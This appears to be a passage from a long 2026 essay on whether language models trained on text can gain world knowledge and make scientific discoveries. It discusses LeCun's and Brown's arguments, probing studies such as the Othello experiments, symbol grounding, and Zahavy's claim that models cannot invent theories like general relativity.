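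Hendrycks's and Chen's groups both measure machines against people, but they reached opposite conclusions within four months of each other. Newer models explain little of the disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues require every ability on their list, so a system that scores zero on any one of them fails, whereas Chen and his colleagues look for enough breadth and depth overall. The case of Henry Molaison favours the looser standard. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, yet his IQ stayed above average and few people would deny that he had general intelligence. Still, an employer looking to replace a well-educated adult would want to know if a system had scored zero on one of the abilities.

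### Problems on paper and problems on the road

AGI once included physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and "grease a car". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

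This history was the background to an exchange in July 2026. Andrew Gordon Wilson, who had worked with Goldblum on the no-free-lunch theorem, said that models now beat most people on most problems that can be solved "on paper". LeCun responded with the examples of cars and household robots.

LeCun's examples do not contradict Wilson's claim, because driving a car and clearing a table cannot be done on paper, and the two were counting different problems. If a model beats most people on 90% of paper problems and 10% of physical ones, then it beats them on 82% of a list with nine paper problems for every physical one. If the list has nine physical problems for every paper one, the figure is 18%. Wilson could call this model more general than most people and LeCun could call it narrow, without either being wrong about what it can do.

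They were also comparing machines with "most people" at tasks some of which people have practised much more than others. Most adults in rich countries have driven for years, but few have practised solving differential equations, so a machine can beat most people at the equations without coming close to a specialist. Wilson's claim is therefore weaker than it sounds when applied to science, where a machine would compete with specialists.

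The right list depends on the job. A chemist has problems on both lists, but nearly all of a mathematician's are on Wilson's, so a robot's trouble washing dishes is no reason to doubt that a model could solve the mathematician's problems.

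## Whether written language carries enough knowledge of the world

Many of a chemist's problems are about substances that a text-only system has never seen or handled. It has only what people wrote about them. Yann LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, debated in late 2025 whether that is enough. The event page from the host, Pioneer Works, titled *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, gives the question as whether language models "really understand you". When the moderator asked whether the models understand meaning, Brown answered yes and LeCun answered "sort of", according to *Do LLMs Understand*, Thoughtful Technologist's summary of the debate.

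### Why prediction might require knowledge

The Decoder reports that Brown compares next-token prediction to evolution. A simple rule, such as having more offspring or making fewer prediction errors, can produce great complexity at a large enough scale. Brown thinks that predicting text well enough eventually requires understanding the universe the text is about.

Suppose a physics exercise ends "A ball dropped from 20 metres hits the ground after about". The next token should be "2", for two seconds. For 45 metres it should be "3", and for 80 metres "4". A network could memorise these three answers, but such exercises use many different heights. A network that has learned to compute something close to √(2h/g), where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity, will get a low penalty on all of them.

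But a network can also lower the penalty in simpler ways. Answers to school exercises tend to be small whole numbers, and a network that had learned only this would do much better than chance. Brown's argument therefore gives a reason to expect some knowledge of physics in the network, but someone still has to check whether it is there.

Brown's evidence is that Google's system beat all but the top twelve people at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems that were not in its training data, and that researchers have found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He doesn't think it matters much that models need far more data than people, because chess programs also play many more games than any person and end up stronger than everyone.

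### An Othello board inside a network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal moves, with each token naming a square. The training data did not include the board or the rules.

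After training, the model's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without any game that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%, so it could not simply have memorised games.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, researchers trained a probe, a second and much smaller network that predicts whether each square is black, white or empty from the first network's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe misclassified about 26%, so the probe alone doesn't explain the low error rate.

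A network might contain information that it never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, then looked at which moves the network predicted. Across 1,000 tests, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors measured against the legal moves on the altered board, while the original predictions averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59).

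*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the result with a story about a crow that overhears people playing Othello and starts calling out legal moves. Someone finds a copy of the board on the crow's perch and rearranges the pieces. If the crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new position, it must be using the copy.

Later experiments strengthened the finding. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network stores each disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than as black or white, and that a very simple probe can read the board once this is known. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which learned the board layout with up to 99%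 accuracy.

Othello is an easy case, though, because the rules never change and a list of moves determines the position exactly. A paragraph about a chemical reaction, by contrast, leaves out most of what happened in the flask.

### Places and dates

Ordinary text is closer to what a scientist writes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the internal activity of Llama-2, a family of models that Meta trained on text, encodes where places are. They ran 39,585 place names through each model and recorded its activity at the last token of each name. Then they fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from this activity, and tested it on names they had held back. They did the same with dates. The table gives the share of the variation in position or date that the formula explained for the largest model, where 1 would be perfect.

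| What the formula predicted | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Position of places around the world | 0.91 |
| Position of places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Position of places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.75 |

New York comes last, probably because few people write about individual bridges and schools.

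Gurnee and Tegmark worried that the model might have learned only which country each place is in. The formula could then put every French town in the middle of France and still score well. So they fitted it again with whole countries left out. The error for places in the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5. The predictions tended to put these places in the right direction from everywhere else, but not in exactly the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned geography and not just which country each place is in. In another test, changing the activity of a single neuron changed a smaller model's answer about the decade in which a famous work was written.

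*World Properties without World Models* (2026) casts doubt on how much of a model this is. It repeats the tests with static word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from how often words appear near each other. These vectors do no reasoning, yet they predict the locations of places and people's years of death fairly well. Vectors for Wikipedia entries predict years of death as well as the smallest Llama-2 model does. The language models' advantage is mostly in finding the right country or century, and much less in arranging places within a country. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains where the maps come from. How often two place names appear together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of dates.

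These results weaken the claim that Llama-2 has a world model, an internal model of how things behave that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that even a perfect map would not be a world model in this sense. But the results strengthen the claim that text carries knowledge of the world, since even simple word counts contain rough information about where places are. There is similar evidence for colour. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Mostafa Abdou and others found that a text-trained model's internal activity for colour words partly matches the three-dimensional space in which scientists arrange the colours people see.

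### Comparing text models with image models

If text and pictures reflect the same world, models trained on either might learn to organise things in the same way. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models converge like this as they grow, and called the idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they used an image model to find the ten most similar pictures, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. They measured how closely the two models agreed by the share of the two lists that overlapped.

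Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that an image model and a language model scored 0.135 on this set, meaning they shared a little over one neighbour in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. When the neighbours could come from 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Two models of the same kind, such as two image models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on sets this large. The image model might match a photo of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the caption with one about the same make of car. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

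Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), by contrast, find in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that most of the apparent similarity in overall structure disappears after they correct for model size, while agreement about close neighbours remains. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute such differences between studies to how strict their criteria for agreement are, and note that the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis comes from one of the weaker criteria.

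In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) train a text network to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same scene. With only 109 million parameters, it scores 0.184 on the Wikipedia test, while the best ordinary language model tested, with 72 billion, scores 0.154. So text seems to hold more information about how things look than next-token prediction extracts. The network never saw a picture, but somebody had to know which descriptions belonged to the same scene, and the sentences themselves don't contain that knowledge.

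In science, the details missing from written language matter most in fields such as pathology, where people have to tell apart cells that most of us would describe in the same words.

### Three arguments about meaning

Some philosophers and linguists think that no amount of such evidence could show that a text-only system knows what its words mean. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which symbols to send back, based only on the shapes of the symbols he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. A computer also handles symbols only by their shape, so Searle infers that running a program, whatever the program is, cannot be enough for understanding.

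Many of Searle's critics reply that the whole system understands, and that the man in the room is only a part of it. Whether such a system could do science does not depend on who is right, because Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect. If people passed in chemistry problems, the room would solve them, whether or not it understood them.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a related argument in 1990, using the example of a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every symbol in the dictionary is defined only by other symbols. Harnad inferred that symbols cannot get their meaning only from other symbols, so at least some must be connected through the senses to the things they stand for, which is called grounding. Only some words need direct grounding. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from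 the phrase "a striped horse", and then recognise one on sight.

The relations between words contain more information about what the words stand for than the dictionary suggests. Balestriero and LeCun cite earlier work in which researchers matched the words of two languages without any translated examples, by rotating one set of word vectors until it lined up with the other. Balestriero and LeCun use a similar method to align their text network with an image model, using unpaired captions and pictures. When they test the result on photographs of 100 kinds of thing, the right name is among the first five guesses 64% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. This suggests that a system trained on text already has much of the structure it needs, and that grounding its words might take fairly little extra data. It does not refute Harnad, because the image model supplies the connection to things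 seen.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known version of this argument aimed at language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander reports being attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across bears or sticks, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. The octopus gets only the words, so they infer that a system trained only on the form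 of language cannot learn meaning.

The bear example is meant to show that missing meaning would have practical consequences. That part of the argument is weaker now, because a current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. However, many people have written about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. A fairer test for science would be a situation that nobody has described, so that the system has to combine what it has read about the parts. The ball exercises and the Othello positions that no game can reach suggest that this is possible when the text reveals the rules. It is much less clear whether a system can do this when the rules are unknown.

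In *Language models and the ineffable*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out that a test of a text-only model needs a question and an answer in words. If both can be put into words, a system could in principle learn from words how to get from one to the other, perhaps by a route no human uses. So tests in language can hardly reveal what language leaves out. Trott's examples of things that resist description include faces and physical pain. Language can express finished scientific results, which have to be written down to be published, but it may not be able to express the work that leads to them.

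### LeCun's argument about continuous data

LeCun's objection is about the kind of data, and it would apply even to a system that understood every word. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite. LeCun argues that this method fails for video because the future of a scene is "basically an infinite list of possibilities" (quoted in The Decoder). Even a single greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, too many for any network to list a probability for each.

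However, the number of possibilities cannot be the whole problem, because text has many too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Language models can still generate text because they predict one token at a time, and a network can likewise predict a picture one pixel at a time.

LeCun has a better point about noise. Anyone who drops a bottle knows that it will fall and may splash, but nobody can predict where each droplet will land. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun says that a network trained to predict video pixel by pixel produces a blurry average of the possible futures. Nearly all of the error that training reduces comes from details like the droplets, so training does little to improve the network's predictions of the fall. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that cutting images into small squares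 and treating these as words doesn't work very well either, for the same reason.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One part of the network turns the scene into an abstract representation, and another part predicts the next representation instead of the next picture. The representation can leave out the droplets, but if it were the same for every scene, the predictions would always be correct and tell us nothing, so the training has to penalise that. Language Log's *AMI not AGI* reprints the summary of a 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a version for video. The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct robot arms to pick up and place objects in two laboratories where no data had been collected. It had to be combined with a language model to answer questions about videos.

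LeCun compares this to what scientists do. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure, volume and temperature and leaves out the position and speed of every molecule. He considers finding quantities like these to be "at the root of science".

That comparison also supports the view that written language carries enough knowledge. A model that reads about gases gets the concepts of pressure and temperature ready-made, and someone who writes that the bottle fell and smashed has already left out the droplets. Rothschild explains the success of language models this way. Language records the facts people care about and drops the rest, which is why the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while thirty seconds of very poor video takes up about 2.5. On this view, reasoning about many subjects becomes manageable once people have described them in language.

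Noise is a serious problem for a system that learns from raw camera or sensor data, but a small one for a system that reads scientists' reports. The problem returns for the second system when existing concepts don't fit the data. Kepler's third law was easy to find in a table that listed each planet's distance from the Sun, but someone first had to think of that distance as a quantity to list.

### What a four-year-old has seen

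LeCun also argues from quantity. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

The largest language models learn from about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person around 400,000 years to read. A child takes in as much data by sight in four years.

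The figures have changed over time. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a 2024 interview, LeCun put the optic nerves at 20 megabytes a second and the text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which meant the child had received about fifty times as much data as the text contained. The Decoder's report on the 2025 debate still gives 20 megabytes a second, but its total of 10¹⁴ bytes requires a rate of 2 megabytes a second. The lower rate is close to a 2006 estimate of about 10 million bits a second for one eye, which neuroscientists extrapolated to humans from recordings of guinea pig retinas.

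Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, however, because most of what a child sees is the same as a moment before. Stored at the quality of Rothschild's poor video, the child's four years would take up about 5 × 10¹² bytes, less than a twentieth of LeCun's figure. Standard software usually compresses text to about a quarter of its size, which would leave the text about five times as large as the video. Poor video leaves out details that a child may use, so this doesn't prove that text holds more. But which of the two is larger depends on how one compresses the data.

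LeCun accepts that vision is redundant and considers this an advantage. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces his argument that self-supervised learning, in which a network predicts one part of its data from another, needs redundancy. LeCun is right that nobody could learn anything from a stream in which no part helped to predict any other, but a child learns less from the thousandth falling spoon than from the first. The quantity of video can't explain the difference between children and machines, because V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than sixty times as many hours of video as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake, and LeCun said in 2026 that no machine could yet do what a ten-year-old can.

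The subject of the data also matters. A child learns a lot about gravity from four years in a home and a playground, but nothing about enzymes or the moons of Jupiter, both of which a text corpus covers.

People born blind are a natural test of the argument. They receive almost none of the 10¹⁴ bytes, but blindness alone does not prevent normal intelligence. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight at about the age of one, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on optics. In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that people born blind often disagreed with sighted people about the usual colour of familiar things, but the two groups made very similar predictions about which unfamiliar objects would share a colour, and explained them in similar ways. The blind participants had learned how colour works, mostly from what people say about it, but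 had missed some of the particular facts.

Blind children have touch, hearing and bodies that move, so these cases show only that a person can do without visual data. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from the age of 19 months, seems a closer match to a text-only system. The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) notes that people in AI debates often cite her as evidence for learning through language. But Keller connected her first words to things by touch. Her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while water from a pump ran over the other. Keller then learned about most of the world through language, roughly as Harnad's argument would predict for someone who starts with a few grounded words.

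### Language and reasoning in the brain

*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that systems that can manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". Brain research gives some reason to distinguish language ability from intelligence. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, scans volunteers while they read sentences and then strings of made-up words, to find the areas in each person's brain that respond more strongly to the sentences. These areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, are active when people listen, read or speak. They respond little when the same people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or hold a list in memory, tasks that rely on other areas.

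A brain scan cannot show whether people need an area for a task, so brain damage is better evidence. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The men could not reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man". But they could solve both 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, where order matters much as it does in those sentences, and they could do sums with brackets. Other people with severe aphasia can still play chess. In 2024 Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used such evidence to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication, not thought.

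There is good evidence that an adult can reason without using language. However, the patients had all learned to speak long before they fell ill, and language may have helped them learn arithmetic.

Patients who can still reason after losing language show that reasoning can happen without language, but not that a system trained on text cannot reason. That would require showing that nothing could learn to reason from language, which no study of people without language could establish. For example, a man who can still subtract after losing his words may have learned subtraction from a teacher who explained it in words.

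Language models are named for the data they are trained on, and are not artificial copies of the brain's language areas. Training favours whatever improves prediction, including reasoning, and nothing restricts the network to what those areas do in people.

The research does support LeCun's warning that fluent language can fool people. In healthy adults, fluent speech and sound reasoning usually go together, so people take fluency as a sign of reasoning. A machine may be fluent without reasoning well, so it is safer to test its reasoning directly, with new problems whose answers someone can check.

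Rothschild lists Fedorenko among those who think language contributes relatively little to thought, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson from AI. As of 2024, no AI system could reason across many subjects without extensive training in language, though Rothschild leaves open how far human thought depends on it. He and Fedorenko could both be largely right. Many animals solve problems without language, so evolution must have produced some reasoning before anyone spoke, and a newborn child inherits the results. A language model has no such inheritance and must learn to reason from its training.

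## Whether a language model could invent a new physical theory

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a current language model could not have invented general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, from what Einstein knew at the time. He thinks language models have learned two of the three kinds of reasoning that science needs. But he calls them "structurally incapable" of the step that gave the theory its starting assumptions, because he thinks that step requires simulated physical experience, which text does not supply. He argues from this one historical case and reports no experiments.

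### Einstein's cycle and Peirce's three inferences

In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew scientific discovery as a cycle that starts from sense experience. The scientist jumps from there to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, then uses logic to derive particular consequences and compares them with experience. Einstein wrote that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms, only intuition.

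Zahavy combines this cycle with three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Peirce's own illustration was a bag of beans:

- Deduction goes from a rule (all the beans from this bag are white) and a case (these beans are from this bag) to a result (these beans are white). If the premises are true, so is the conclusion.
- Induction goes from cases and results (many beans from this bag, all of them white) to the rule.
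- Abduction goes from the rule and a result (some white beans on the table) to the case (they came from this bag). It is a guess, since the beans may have come from somewhere else.

In Zahavy's view, language models do induction when they find patterns in huge amounts of text, and deduction when they prove theorems. He calls the jump to axioms abduction, a term he extends to include guessing a new rule. The extension matters because a doctor who infers measles from a rash chooses from a list of known diseases, while Einstein had no such list from which to choose his assumptions.

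Peirce later described abduction differently. Someone notices a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. But they must already have thought of the hypothesis to reason this way. Peirce's scheme helps to assess a guess but doesn't explain where the guess came from, so Zahavy needs a separate account of that.

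### Einstein's route to general relativity

Einstein's special relativity of 1905 rests on two postulates. The laws of physics are the same for all observers who move at constant velocity, and they all measure the same speed of light. The theory did not cover gravity. In 1907, while writing a review of it, Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity, and that a hammer they dropped would stay beside them. This realisation led him to the equivalence principle, which states that within a small region gravity has the same effects as acceleration.

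By 1912 he had inferred that gravity bends light and slows clocks, but he had no general equations. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces. In 1913 the two came very close to the right equations and rejected them, because they wrongly believed that these did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. They published a clumsier set instead. Einstein spent two more years on the problem before he presented the final version on 25 November 1915:

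Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ.

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes matter and energy, and κ is a constant.

Zahavy considers the work on general relativity from 1913 to 1915 mostly deduction and search. He accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions, and that current systems could in principle have found the 1913 mistake. He claims only that a model could not have come up with the assumptions.

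He also limits the argument to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics needs jumps too, but that mathematicians can explore abstract structures instead of the physical world. This concession is hard to reconcile with "structurally incapable", since a language model can work with abstract structures in symbols. In May 2026, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, regards this as a real conceptual advance, according to 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for China's Science and Technology Daily. Mullainathan adds that the advance combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and does not compare it to Einstein's work.

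### How much error Newton's theory left

Zahavy's main argument against induction is that Einstein had almost no error to learn from. A neural network improves by reducing a penalty for wrong predictions, and Newton's theory made very few. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known anomaly was that Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves around about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts. That is about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, or one twelve-millionth of a full circle. Removing this error would hardly improve a model's average score. Astronomers had tried to explain the anomaly with a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, which was a much smaller change than giving up Newton's theory.

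But average error is the wrong measure here. By the 1890s astronomers knew the discrepancy to within a few arcseconds, so it was many times larger than the uncertainty in their measurements. Einstein also took it more seriously than Zahavy suggests. In December 1907 he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain it with a relativistic theory of gravity. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that the clumsy equations accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. The final theory predicts an extra shift per orbit of

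6πGM ÷ (c²a(1 − e²)),

where M is the Sun's mass, G the gravitational constant, c the speed of light, a Mercury's average distance from the Sun and e a measure of how stretched its orbit is. This comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein therefore did have an error signal, which counted against one theory and in favour of the next. Zahavy is right, though, that nobody could have read the equivalence principle off Mercury's orbit.

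A second signal was a contradiction between existing theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy grants that a model could find such contradictions by searching the literature, much as it finds bugs in a program, but he replies that finding a fault is different from fixing it. Yet he also calls it deduction to propose a field theory of gravity modelled on James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. That is an odd use of the word. Nothing guarantees that gravity resembles electromagnetism, so someone who proposes such a theory is guessing at an explanation. If language models can make such proposals, they can already do part of what Zahavy calls the jump.

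In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory that made gravity compatible with special relativity and was more conservative than Einstein's. It predicts that gravity does not bend light and that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 7 arcseconds a century in the wrong direction. So knowing only that Newtonian gravity contradicted special relativity could lead a good physicist to a new theory, but it did not determine which new theory was correct.

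### Whether the falling observer has to feel anything

Zahavy thinks Einstein made up for the lack of data by simulating physical experience in his head, first imagining an observation and then looking for its explanation. In one version of the thought experiment, a physicist stands in a closed lift far from any planet while something pulls the lift upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. If the physicist lets go of a ball 1.25 metres above the floor, the floor reaches it half a second later, the same time the ball would take to fall that far on Earth. The floor would also reach a hammer and a feather at the same moment if the physicist released them together from the same height. In Zahavy's account, Einstein recognised the imagined feeling of standing in the lift as the remembered feeling of weight and concluded that the two were the same phenomenon.

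Einstein did say that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, and that its elements were visual and sometimes muscular. That is good evidence of how he thought, but other people might reach the same principle by a different route. The reasoning can be put into words:

1. All bodies fall with the same acceleration.
2. A falling person and the things they let go of therefore stay together.
3. So the person cannot detect gravity by watching those things.
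4. Perhaps no other experiment in a small falling room could detect it either.

The first statement had been in books since Galileo, and the next two follow from it. The fourth does not, because we can't infer anything certain about light or clocks from dropped objects. Bodily sensation does not support it either. Light crosses a lift three metres wide in about 10 nanoseconds. In that time, an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared makes its path appear to bend by ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which is less than the width of a proton and far too small to feel. Einstein extended a pattern from falling bodies to the whole of physics, probably because he expected the laws of nature to be general.

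Many people had fallen or ridden in lifts before 1907, and many had described the sensation of falling. But the thought that it had anything to do with a theory of gravity was rare. This doesn't prove that a language model could have had that thought, but if models can't, their lack of a body seems a doubtful explanation.

Zahavy hopes that world models will supply the missing experience. His example is Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates environments a user can act in. An AI with such a simulator could cut the lift's cable and see what happened. But a simulator trained on video reproduces the regularities in its videos, and nothing in them would lead it to bend light by less than the width of a proton. A simulator that people program is similarly limited to the physics they put into it. Simulation could help with the second and third steps, which a language model can also carry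 out in words.

Zahavy considers Chollet's ARC puzzles tests of abduction, because each has a hidden rule and too few examples to find it statistically. Within a year of Zahavy's paper, leading models had nearly solved them. He could reply that the puzzles don't involve physical interaction. The ARC-AGI-3 games require players to discover rules by acting, and GPT-6.2 has completed them, but people designed those rules for players to find.

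### Predicting orbits without finding Newton's law

Zahavy also cites an experiment on whether a network that predicts orbits learns the physics behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets moving under Newton's laws and turned their positions into sequences of tokens. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these sequences, each from a different solar system. The network then predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

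Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing about gravity. To find out whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on each planet. In one test they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In another they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. A separate program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions.

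Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program never recovered this law and instead found a different formula for each of five sets of simulated galaxies. One was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and another was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the same method recovered the correct law every time.

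They found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network to draw the board from a list of moves, the board it drew was often wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves. This qualifies the earlier finding that such networks keep track of the board. A network may store as much of the board as it needs to predict moves but have trouble using that information for anything else.

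The orbit experiment is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without grasping the underlying law, but weaker evidence about what a large language model could do. The orbit network was tiny by current standards, was not trained on physics texts, and did not work through problems in writing. Its position data were also coarse. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps covering 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so one step is about 2.1 million kilometres. In a week, the Sun's pull moves the Earth only about 1.1 million kilometres away from a straight path, or about half a step. The effect of the force was in the data, but the network had to combine many positions to detect it.

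*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to assumptions that the network lacked. An ordinary language model treats two neighbouring positions as unrelated tokens until training teaches it otherwise. The same kind of network learned the Newtonian model when it had a few simple assumptions built in, such as that nearby positions are similar. The result also depended on how much past data the network could see. A network that saw a long stretch of an orbit learned Kepler's geometry, while one that saw only the latest positions learned to use forces. With so little history, the network has no ellipse to recognise, so it must predict the next position from where the planet is, how fast it is moving and what is pulling it.

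The built-in assumptions were general and none of them was about gravity, but the people who chose them already knew which law they wanted the network to find.

### Testing abduction directly

A more direct test of a language model is to secretly change the rules of a system and ask the model what changed. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, July 2026) does this with a test called Elenchos. The test starts from a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language for computation in which everything is a function, and may alter some of its rules. The model has to decide from the system's behaviour whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones.

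Inventing a physical theory is somewhat like finding that 3 + 5 now equals 9 and having to work out what changed. Perhaps all sums are now too large by one, or only sums of odd numbers, or only this one. Someone has to think of these possibilities before they can test them.

Models often noticed that a system had changed but had trouble identifying the changes. When several changes interacted, the models often found only some of them. More time to reason helped a little, though Steiglechner and colleagues describe this finding as preliminary.

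This partly supports Zahavy, since models were worse at explaining a surprise than at noticing one. But it does not support his diagnosis that they lack the physical experience abduction requires. The lambda calculus consists entirely of symbols, and a memory of falling or carrying something heavy would not help anyone work out which of its rules had changed. If models struggle with abduction there, they must be missing something else.

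Models also show weaknesses on other tests. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally did worse at abduction than at deduction in short logical arguments. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks from 27 existing datasets. When GPT-5.6 Luna could write out its reasoning, it chose the better of two explanations for everyday events 93% of the time. In medical cases where it had to propose the diagnosis itself, it was right 66% of the time. The two tasks also differ in subject, so the gap doesn't show how much harder it is to think up a hypothesis than to choose one.

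The most worrying result for science comes from a task in which models had to name the group behind a cyberattack. They received the evidence in four to six instalments and gave an answer after each, but they rarely changed their first answer. Salimi and colleagues had switched off or minimised the models' hidden reasoning for this task, and the eight models did not include the strongest of late 2026, so better systems may revise their answers more readily. Einstein was also slow to abandon a bad theory, and defended his 1913 equations for about two years.

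### Training a model only on old text

Nobody can test a current model by asking it to discover general relativity, because it has read the answer many times. Disguising the question only sometimes keeps the model from recognizing it. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the evidence. Three of the five episodes came from the history of science, such as the choice between Einstein's view of moving bodies and Hendrik Lorentz's older theory of the ether, and the other two were invented. The model was right in 87% of trials with the real names but only 48% with the names disguised, where guessing would give 50%. Even with disguised names, it got the relativity episode right every time, because the characteristic formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the episode.

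A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. Demis Hassabis proposed such an "Einstein test" for AGI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Developers would train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

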